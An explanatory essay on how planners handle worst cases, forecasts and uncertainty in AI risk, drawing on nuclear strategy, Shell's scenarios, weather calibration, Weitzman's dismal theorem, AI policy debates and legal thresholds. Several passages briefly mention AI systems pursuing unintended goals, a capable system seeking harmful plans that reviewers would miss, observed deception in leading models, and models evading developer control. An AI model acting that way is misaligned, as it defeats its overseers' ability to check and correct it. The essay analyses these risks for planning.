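# Worst-case scenarios and ranges of outcomes in AI risk forecasting and communication

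## Worst cases, forecasts and ranges: the basic ideas

Governments, companies and researchers who plan for advanced artificial intelligence have to describe futures without precedent. Some describe the most severe outcome they are willing to take seriously, and some write one detailed story. Others present several contrasting futures, or assign probabilities to dates and harms. Most of these methods come from nuclear strategy, the oil business and weather forecasting.

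The research group Convergence Analysis sorts the feared harms from AI into four kinds: deliberate misuse (engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure, mass surveillance), races between companies or states that push everyone toward danger, accidents in systems too complex to predict, and AI systems that pursue goals their operators never intended. The worst versions of these harms end in human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

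Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive vary widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected estimates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. They define AGI roughly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some leaders of the top AI laboratories expected it within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. These estimates differ partly because the definitions differ and partly because the survey is older, and researchers' forecasts can shift quickly. The median answer to the first question had been 2060 just a year earlier. But Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organization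 and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both dates and risks.

Estimates of the danger from AI differ by orders of magnitude, and debate does not seem to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated existential risks for months with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. According to Convergence Analysis, the specialists gave much higher probabilities of extinction from AI, and neither group persuaded the other.

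### Scenarios, forecasts and a skewed set of dates

A scenario is a coherent description of how the future could unfold, and it need not carry a probability. A forecast attaches a probability, or a distribution of probabilities, to a statement about the future. "A company automates its own research and loses control of the result" could be the starting point of a scenario. "There is a 10 percent chance that this happens before 2030" is a forecast, provided everyone knows what would count as losing control.

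Suppose an adviser gives the official the following distribution for when AGI might arrive, under a definition they have agreed on. The numbers are invented.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 14% | 29% |
| 2030 | 10% | 39% |
| 2031 | 7% | 46% |
| 2032 | 6% | 52% |
| 2033–2040 | 24% (3% a year) | 76% |
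| 2041–2060 | 14% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. The median is 2032, the year in which the running total first passes 50 percent. The two differ because the distribution is skewed, rising quickly and then trailing off over decades. An adviser who names 2029 as the most likely year is correct, but also gives a 71 percent chance that AGI will come later than that or not at all. The mode also depends on how the years are grouped. If 2033–2040 is treated as one period, it becomes the most likely period in the table. There is no average year because "never" has no date.

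A tail is the low-probability, extreme end of a distribution. This distribution has two tails, and which one is bad depends on who is using the forecast. For a government with no plans, the early tail is the bad one, so its worst case for timing is 2027, which has a 5 percent probability. Someone who hopes that AI will cure a disease may dread the late tail more.

A worst-case scenario is the most severe outcome that the analyst is willing to consider. It needs a course of events as well as a year, because AGI could arrive in 2027 and go well, or in 2050 and go terribly. It also needs a stated boundary, because one can nearly always imagine something worse. For example, an analyst who ignores any year with less than a one-in-ten chance would start planning at 2028 and leave out 2027. Governments often set this boundary with a "reasonable worst case", an official planning scenario that is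 severe but plausible enough to prepare for.

"Range" can mean a numerical interval, such as the years 2028 to 2060, which hold 85 percent of the adviser's probability. It can also mean a set of contrasting scenarios, which may include no numbers. Four well-chosen scenarios might describe very different worlds and still leave out most of what could happen, so readers should not treat such a set as an 85 percent interval.

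### Risk and deep uncertainty

In a situation of risk, people can put usable probabilities on the outcomes. Weather is the standard case. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, sets out the simplest decision of this kind. Bad weather occurs with probability *p* and causes a loss *L* to anyone unprotected. Protection costs *C* and prevents the whole loss. Expected loss is the sum over outcomes of probability times loss, so going unprotected has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Protection is therefore worth buying when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*L*. A grower who can spend $5,000 to save a $100,000 crop should act whenever the chance of frost is above 5 percent. The grower can decide this from the forecast probability and their own finances without knowing any meteorology, and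 the forecaster doesn't need to know those finances.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Suppose the official faces the same kind of choice as the grower, with one adviser who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance and another who gives it 20 percent. If a measure costs a ten-thousandth of the loss it would prevent, both advisers should favor it, so their disagreement does not affect the decision. If it costs a twentieth, the second adviser should favor it and the first should oppose it. Averaging their numbers would give an answer, but it would hide the disagreement that matters to the decision. Real advisers also disagree about how large the loss would be and whether the measure would work. Planners in such situations therefore look for robust actions, which do acceptably well under a stated test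 in most or all of the scenarios considered.

A scenario can be useful without a probability. Sarma and colleagues observe that defense planners work out responses to a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for a consensus on its odds; they pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding. A scenario can also expose a missing capability. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) gives the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which revealed a lack of surge capacity in medical facilities and conflicts between state and federal policymaking. Those findings would stand whether the chance of such an attack were one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, but how much it is worth spending to fix the gaps does depend on the probability.

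Montgomery and Nelson describe this as a switch from probabilistic to possibilistic thinking, a term they take from the sociologist Lee Clarke. The analyst concentrates on impacts and stops trying to estimate likelihoods. They see it as a remedy for treating a small probability as zero. Before September 11, 2001, for example, the US agencies responsible for domestic security and aviation had warnings about aircraft as weapons, judged the plot highly unlikely, and did not act. But a frightening scenario can also make people forget about likelihood altogether.

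### Scenario planning at RAND and Shell

The French government, RAND and the US military began using scenario planning in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). RAND, which then worked for the US Air Force, had first tried to derive a nuclear strategy by calculation. According to *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), RAND's model produced a plan to overwhelm Soviet air defenses with a fleet of aging turboprop bombers. The planes would carry no bombs, because the United States lacked the fissile material to arm them.

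Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, instead proposed studying invented cases, because two nuclear-armed sides had never fought a nuclear war and there was no record to learn from. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) defines scenarios as attempts to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. The detail mattered because it forced analysts to deal with dynamics that they could avoid as long as they stayed abstract. To critics who found scenarios divorced from reality, Kahn replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that real history often looks implausible too. He also conceded that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out.

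Pierre Wack, an economist, brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where his early attempts failed. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes how his team in France combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the country's oil regulations, to get four futures, and found that these did not help anyone make decisions. The first set of scenarios for Shell's top management did not help either. These managers regularly risked $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling, but for those decisions they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and ways to spread the risk. The scenarios gave them nothing comparable to reason with.

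Wack responded by separating what was still uncertain from what was already settled. Anyone who sees heavy monsoon rain fall on the upper Ganges, for example, can predict a flood downstream within days. In oil, the settled fact was that no major exporter had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the revenue, so the countries with the most oil to spare had good reason to leave some of it in the ground. In September 1972 the planners presented one family of scenarios in which supply was disrupted around 1975, and another in which oil stayed plentiful. The second family was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to expect plentiful oil, and it brought probabilities into Shell's scenarios indirectly. One of its members, the "three-miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil province at once, and Shell's exploration staff gave each province only a 30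 percent chance. If there were just three provinces and the finds were independent, the chance of all three would be less than 3 percent.

The disruption came in the fall of 1973, about two years earlier than in the scenarios. Shell's reputation for foresight rests largely on this episode, and the main account of it comes from Wack, who ran the work. But Wack acknowledges that the work changed little at first, with no more than a third of the company's critical decision centers acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentation. For the 1973 round, the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis was delayed by five or fifteen years, to measure Shell's regret if it prepared too soon. Regret here means how much worse an action does in a scenario than the best available action would have done.

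### Probabilities, from rain to geopolitics

Meteorologists had meanwhile been learning to attach numbers to their forecasts. Wilks traces the first recognizably modern example, a numerical probability for a clearly defined event, to a 1920 paper by Hallenbeck. The US Weather Bureau began officially issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. Each was the probability that at least a hundredth of an inch of precipitation would fall at a particular measuring point within the forecast period.

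At first nobody knew how far to trust these numbers. In 1966 the meteorologist Edward Epstein judged that when a forecaster announced 50 percent, the true chance might well lie anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Checking the forecasts against the weather settled the question. If it rains on about half of the days for which forecasters said 50 percent, the forecasts are calibrated and users can take them at face value. Half a year of US rain forecasts in 1980 supplied about 12,000 cases to check, and few other fields have anywhere near as many.

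Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, applied the same discipline to politics. Scoblic and Tetlock report that in a study published in 2005, experts on world affairs did little better than random guessing, and events they had called certain happened only 80 percent of the time. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as level playing fields that reveal which people, teams or algorithms give the more accurate probabilities. Tetlock and Mellers's team won, partly by training its volunteers to counter common biases. Its best forecasters scored 30 percent better than career CIA analysts, even though the analysts had access to classified information and the forecasters did not.

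The questions had to pass what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer a question without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" and "Will AI be dangerous?" are too vague.

Forecasts are also limited by how far ahead they look. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters become hard to tell from guessers three to five years out. Results over longer horizons are more mixed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* scored judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. So expertise can help at long range on some subjects, but it is hard to know in advance which. AI forecasters do not yet have a record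 of that kind, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts to calibrate against among the field's main weaknesses. A 20 percent chance of AGI by some date therefore lacks the support that 12,000 checked cases give a 20 percent chance of rain.

### What each product is for

A worst case is meant for testing preparations. It helps planners find out which capabilities would run short and who has the authority to act, but it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen.

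A single detailed story can show how events might connect. One example is AI 2027, a widely read 2025 account of a race to superhuman AI. Each added detail tends to make such a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true. If five steps each have an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only 33 percent. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of people who think a war with China set off by a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

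A range of outcomes can be presented as a set of contrasting scenarios or as a probability distribution. Planners use scenarios, like those the UK Government Office for Science drew up for AI in 2030, to see whether a policy that looks wise in one future would fail in another. Scenarios are less useful when they cover every possibility. RAND once offered four futures for China, ranging from triumph to implosion, and a policymaker could reasonably ask which to plan for. A probability distribution addresses that question, and an official needs at least a rough one to compare the cost of a measure with the loss it might prevent. It is less helpful for choosing what to do because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to establish whether a given policy would change that chance.

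Scoblic and Tetlock want planners to combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners would first write the scenarios, then derive from each a cluster of short-term questions that forecasters can answer and events can settle. These questions identify signposts, or observable signs, of which scenario is unfolding. One of their signposts for a scenario in which China triumphs was economic growth above ten percent in 2023; the official figure was about five percent. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for systems that complete several-week software projects on their own. If such systems appeared, planners who had assumed a long wait would have to revise their assumptions.

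## Deciding how much weight the worst case should carry

An official with a list of possible outcomes and a rough probability for each still has to decide how much attention to give the worst one. The usual starting point is expected loss. Suppose the next decade of AI development could go in four ways. The numbers are invented, and the units of loss could be lives, money or a mixture.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
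|---|---|---|---|
| Minor disruption | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moderate harm | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Serious harm | 15% | 30 | 4.5 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Total | 100% | | 56.5 |

The catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening and accounts for 50 of the 56.5 units, or 88 percent. If a critic persuades the official that this probability is ten times too high, it drops to 0.5 percent, and the other 4.5 percentage points move to minor disruption. The total falls to about 11.5 units, and the catastrophe still accounts for 43 percent of it, slightly more than serious harm does.

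Spending should depend on how much loss each measure would remove, so the catastrophe shouldn't automatically get most of the money. Suppose the official can afford one of two programs that cost the same. One would make the catastrophe 1 percent less damaging, which saves 0.5 units. The other would make serious harm 20 percent less damaging, which saves 0.9 units, so it is the better choice even though serious harm makes up only 8 percent of the expected loss. The catastrophe program would be better if it cut the damage by more than 1.8 percent, or by more than 18 percent at the critic's lower probability. The official therefore also needs to estimate how well each measure works, which may be harder for an AI catastrophe than estimating its probability.

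*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI companies' safety policies. Mengesha accepts that prevention dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. But even prevention that is 99 percent reliable will sometimes fail, and few institutions have planned how laboratories, cloud providers and governments would respond together. An extra dollar might therefore do more good if spent on planning that response than on prevention, though only for catastrophes that leave someone able to respond.

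### Irreversible losses and the dismal theorem

One reason to give the worst case extra weight is that some losses are permanent. An insurer that misjudges small risks can raise its prices after a few bad years, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Keeping options open is valuable when better information is on the way, and an irreversible step removes those options.

Precautions can be irreversible too. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) points out that a buildup of greenhouse gases might prove hugely expensive and irreversible, but so might massive investments in carbon-free technology that turn out to be partly unnecessary. AI policy has the same problem. A company cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once it has published them, but a government that gains the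 power to license AI research may also be slow to give it up.

Weitzman's best-known argument concerns catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can measure well. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks very quickly as they get worse, as in a bell curve, and a fat tail if it shrinks slowly. Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve. If analysts knew how wide the curve was, they could safely ignore the most extreme collapses. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true width might be larger than they estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails.

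Weitzman then works out how much people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. The poorer they expect to be, the more the extra unit is worth. If *y* is growth, the unit's value is proportional to *e*^(−*ηy*), where *η* measures aversion to risk, so it rises exponentially as growth becomes more negative. The probability of such a collapse shrinks only as a power of its size. For large enough collapses, the value therefore rises faster than the probability falls, and the expected value is infinite however many observations the analysts have.

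To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption and ties it to a parameter, *λ*, that represents how much people would pay to reduce the risk of a fatal catastrophe. The "dismal theorem" says that the expected value grows without limit as *λ* increases. If *η* is 2 and the catastrophe has probability *q*, people would give up a share *qλ*/(1 + *qλ*) of consumption to remove the risk. For the death of one person, *λ* is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. For the end of civilization, Weitzman tries 1,000 with a probability of 0.5 percent and gets 83 percent of all consumption. He hopes for accuracy to within a factor of ten at best, and the share is 33 percent if *λ* is 100 and 98 percent if it is 10,000, so the analysis can support almost any large sacrifice.

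Weitzman lists pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems" among the other "nightmare scenarios" to which the theorem might apply. In 2009 climate change seemed to him more critical than these, but he offered that ranking as little more than intuition and wanted analysts to decide case by case whether the theorem mattered.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. He gives the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If people regard zero consumption as infinitely bad, they should pay whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies don't behave this way, and it is hard to see why they should. The expected loss is also infinite only if the tail is fat enough, and people are risk-averse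 enough, that the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Nordhaus examined historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail was too thin for the theorem to apply.

That finding is less comforting for AI, because past economic collapses are weak evidence about a technology that did not exist at the time. But Nordhaus also suggests a test that planners can use for any hazard. Suppose officials consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance per year, and decide that nobody may build within 100 meters of a fault. They then repeat the analysis, including rarer earthquakes each time. If the distance levels off, they can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000 and beyond, there is no best policy.

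The four-outcome example can fail this test. Adding an outcome with a loss of 100,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent raises the expected loss by 10 units. Adding another that is a hundred times worse and a hundred times less likely raises it by 10 again. Anyone who can keep inventing such outcomes can justify any amount of spending. Nordhaus avoids this problem by looking at what policies can change. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect government policy on asteroids, however much they add to the expected loss.

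In a later defense, Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the particular mathematics. The idea that best survives Nordhaus's criticism is the modest one that analysts should not treat a small, imprecise probability as zero.

### Maximin, precaution and the asymmetry of costs

A planner without usable probabilities cannot calculate an expected loss, but can follow maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A related rule, minimax regret, uses regret in place of loss. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein mostly criticizes worst-case reasoning but allows that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to follow maximin.

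Maximin can lead to strange decisions when people have probabilities to work with. Suppose a safeguard costs 40 units and would reduce the loss in a catastrophe from 1,000 to 900. An official following maximin buys it, because the worst-case total, including the safeguard, falls from 1,000 to 940. If the catastrophe has a 5 percent probability, the official pays 40 units to reduce the expected loss by 5, and would pay the same if the probability were one in a billion. Maximin also can't be used to choose between options that have the same worst outcome. If human extinction is conceivable whether or not a government slows AI development, maximin favors neither option.

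The precautionary principle comes in several strengths. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Someone who weighs costs and benefits can accept that. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. Weitzman described the dismal theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations with unlimited downside, but wondered whether taking it literally would freeze all progress.

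Advocates of early preparation for AGI often argue that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues present both sides of the argument. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it does not arrive until 2050, the early spending will still have paid for technical staff, monitoring and facilities for testing AI systems, which are useful anyway. But preparing too much also does harm, which is hard to see. Compliance costs favor large companies over startups, restrictions on open-source models concentrate power in a few laboratories, and nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that advocates can defend every additional safety expense by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

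The argument leaves out probability, which the grower needed along with the costs to decide whether to protect a crop from frost. It also leaves out how well the protection works. Protection that would prevent only a tenth of the loss justifies the same expense only if frost is ten times as likely. The argument from asymmetry is most convincing for measures that are cheap and likely to work. Sarma and colleagues apply it to the testing of dangerous capabilities, where building facilities too early is a much smaller loss than not having them when they are needed. It is a weaker argument for a broad ban on AI research, which would cost far more.

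### Why alignment researchers assume the worst

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often assume the worst case. They do so for several reasons, and how they should answer the objection that a scenario is far-fetched depends on which reason they have.

Sometimes an adversary is looking for the worst case. Suppose ten clever people review the plans of a highly capable AI system whose goals conflict with theirs. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible plans are harmful, the system will search for harmful ones that the reviewers would miss. Closing most loopholes achieves little if the system can find one that is still open.

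Training adjusts a model to score well and does not search for a dangerous one. The chance of getting a dangerous model therefore depends on how common such models are among those that training could produce, not merely on whether any exist that would pass training. If half of the models that training could produce were safe, developers would have roughly an even chance of getting a safe one. Some researchers believe nearly all of them are dangerous, but this is an estimate that critics can dispute with evidence.

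Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that keeps messages private under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. Alignment researchers do something similar when they develop a safety method on the assumption that nobody can interpret a model's internal workings. The better objection to this approach is that the assumption makes the problem impossible to solve. Tools for interpreting models will probably exist, but that doesn't refute the approach, because a method that works without them should also work with them.

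Another argument is that people should work on the scenarios where their effort would most improve the chance of a good outcome. Suppose that chance, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research progresses. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the odds are even and about 0.01 when *p* is 1 or 99 percent. An optimist should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected, and a pessimist on scenarios that are better than expected, because success is more uncertain in those scenarios than in the ones they consider typical.

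Unlikely failures can also add up. If an AI project could fail in 100 independent ways, each with a 0.5 percent probability, the chance of at least one failure is 39 percent. The project's managers have good reason to guard against all of them, even though they don't expect any particular one to happen.

These arguments are easy to confuse. An adversary, a high proportion of dangerous models or a long list of possible failures is a reason to expect a bad outcome. The cryptographers' method and the argument about where effort makes a difference are reasons to work on bad outcomes, and can hold even when everyone agrees those outcomes are unlikely. Researchers who discuss disasters all day, and outsiders who hear them, could mistake a research method for a forecast.

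### Probability neglect and worst-case thinking

Sunstein calls the main psychological danger probability neglect. When strong emotions are involved, people focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. Someone who dislikes risk enough might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing $900. But paying the same $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk would be a serious problem, because the expected loss has fallen from 90 cents to less than one cent. Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser write in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people may value removing two dreadful risks almost equally even when one is 20 or more times as likely as the other. Governments make the same mistake, partly because they have to answer to the public.

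Sunstein does not claim that people ignore probability altogether, and people can also make the opposite error of treating a real risk as if it did not exist. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he sees a use for vivid examples, since people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases in which things went wrong. His theory does not discredit everyone who worries about AI catastrophes. An analyst who multiplies a 5 percent probability by a loss of 1,000 has not neglected the probability, though an audience that hears only about the loss may neglect it.

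In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) describes the more extreme habit of imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. *Nightmare Scenario* (Evans, 2012) gives the "1% doctrine" as an example. This doctrine, attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney, says the government should respond to a 1 percent chance of some threats as though it were a certainty, which inflates the expected loss a hundredfold.

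Schneier objects that worst-case thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis, and that it makes an action's proponents prove that the nightmare is impossible. It also rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. And it can support opposite conclusions. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it society might run short of power and collapse. Similarly, one can imagine rapid AI development ending in a loss of human control, and a slowdown ending in domination by a hostile state that did not slow down. Strong versions of the precautionary principle would therefore rule out both courses, which is the standard objection to them.

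Schneier's complaints apply better to airport security than to AI. He wants people to go back to calculating probabilities, and analysts of terrorism can use a record of past attacks to do that. Advisers on AI catastrophes have no such record, and people have long disagreed about what to do without one.

### Policy built on speculative risk

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes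 mostly from events that have not happened yet, so more observation will not remove it. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, as speculative.

They also argue that a sound probability has to come from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgments that vary by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are uncertain as well. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but one leak or flaw could then do enormous damage. Finally, they hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

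In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a measure needs stronger justification when it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. One of their examples is encryption software, which the US government once restricted from export because criminals might use it. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

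In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027) calls the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent. The group argues that if nuclear war has a sound, objective probability, skilled forecasters should roughly agree on it. Yet on the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case but considers the difference one of degree.

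Even if the distinction made sense, the AI Futures Project argues, setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and expected a pandemic. Others thought this forecast depended on too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it. By the time those assumptions had been proven, it was too late for many precautions. The group's general complaint is that people who are very uncertain about a danger act as if they were certain there was none.

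They are right that the probability of nuclear war also rests on judgment, and that an unknown probability is not zero. The COVID example is less persuasive because they picked a case in which the alarm was justified, and one such case cannot show how often alarms of this kind turn out to be right. They also mention a false alarm, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910.

The reply also overstates the position it responds to. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the advice to set speculative risks aside is its own inference, but Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks, early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting AI on evidence that many people find unconvincing, and much of their argument doesn't depend on the word "speculative". Under their definition, a risk can also stop being speculative as evidence comes in. They accept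 that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, although they regard it as an engineering problem.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics object instead that talking about extinction draws money and attention away from harms AI is already causing. Experiments can test whether such talk makes audiences lose interest in present harms. As an argument about priorities, the objection holds only if the two causes compete for the same limited resources and the money would do more good if spent on present harms.

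The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes a version of this argument. It grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but holds that more urgent harms should come first, especially while researchers have limited resources. Narayanan and Kapoor go further. If AI is a normal technology, they write, then job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press become far more important than the catastrophic risks. Their conclusion depends on that premise, which people who expect superintelligence within a few years reject.

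In the four-outcome example, the complaint would be justified if the money can pay for only one program and the official chooses the catastrophe program because catastrophe makes up 88 percent of the expected loss. That choice wastes 0.4 units. But the same calculation can favor the catastrophe program when serious harm is hard to reduce. Urgency alone isn't enough to decide between the programs either, because problems can become harder to solve when they are left for later. The AI Futures Project gives antibiotic resistance, unaffordable housing and the US federal debt as examples from earlier generations.

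Work on present harms and work on the worst case also compete only in part, since incident reports and whistleblower protections can expose both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, separates "decisive" existential risks, such as a sudden takeover by AI, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political institutions. If accumulative risks are real, some work on present harms also addresses the worst case. Still, a research grant or an hour of a legislator's time spent on one can't be spent on the other, so the critics may well have a point in particular cases.

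### Where the law draws the line

US courts have long required some regulators to consider probability. Sunstein cites a 1980 Supreme Court case about the cancer-causing chemical benzene, in which the leading opinion held that the workplace safety agency must show a "significant" risk before regulating. Under the opinion's rough bounds, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be.

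Lawmakers writing rules for advanced AI have no comparable odds to work with. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass casualties and other severe harms. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of such harms from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, insisting on an approach based on empirical evidence.

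A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

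The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

California's threshold is far below extinction. An airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and extinction would kill more than a hundred million times that number, but the legal term covers both. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched scenarios without setting a minimum probability, so the state doesn't have to choose between advisers who estimate 0.1 percent and advisers who estimate 20. Leaving the probability open is easier to defend in a law that mostly requires disclosure than it would be in a ban. The single-incident rule has a larger effect on what counts. A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of a hundred separate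 incidents would not meet the casualty threshold, and the gradual harms that concern Narayanan and Kapoor fall outside the definition.

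## Writing a worst-case scenario for planning

Lawmakers can define a catastrophe without saying how likely it is, but an emergency planner deciding how many hospital beds, inspectors or spare generators to pay for needs a specific disaster, described in enough detail to check preparations against. To write this scenario, the planner chooses the harm, sets a minimum plausibility and a time horizon, states the conditions that must hold, traces the events that lead to the harm, and labels the scenario clearly so that readers don't mistake it for a forecast.

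The British government does this for dozens of hazards. Its classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) covers the most serious risks to the country, and the National Risk Register is the public version. Both set out a reasonable worst case for each risk, leaving aside what the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls "highly unlikely extremes". The river flooding scenario, for example, is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. A hospital manager can then check whether the hospital has enough fuel for an outage that long.

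According to an older Cabinet Office description of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, every department has to write the same kind of scenario because nobody could compare one department's best case with another's worst. The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario from intelligence reports, data or historical precedent, and independent experts review the scenarios for the most wide-ranging risks. Officials then score each scenario's impact from zero to five on indicators such as deaths, evacuations, economic cost and public outrage, and plot the result against the scenario's likelihood.

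### The floor and the horizon

Under that older method, a risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. (Elsewhere the same document gives the floor as 0.00001 percent, which is a hundred times too low.) Attacks could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry one out and that the country was vulnerable to it.

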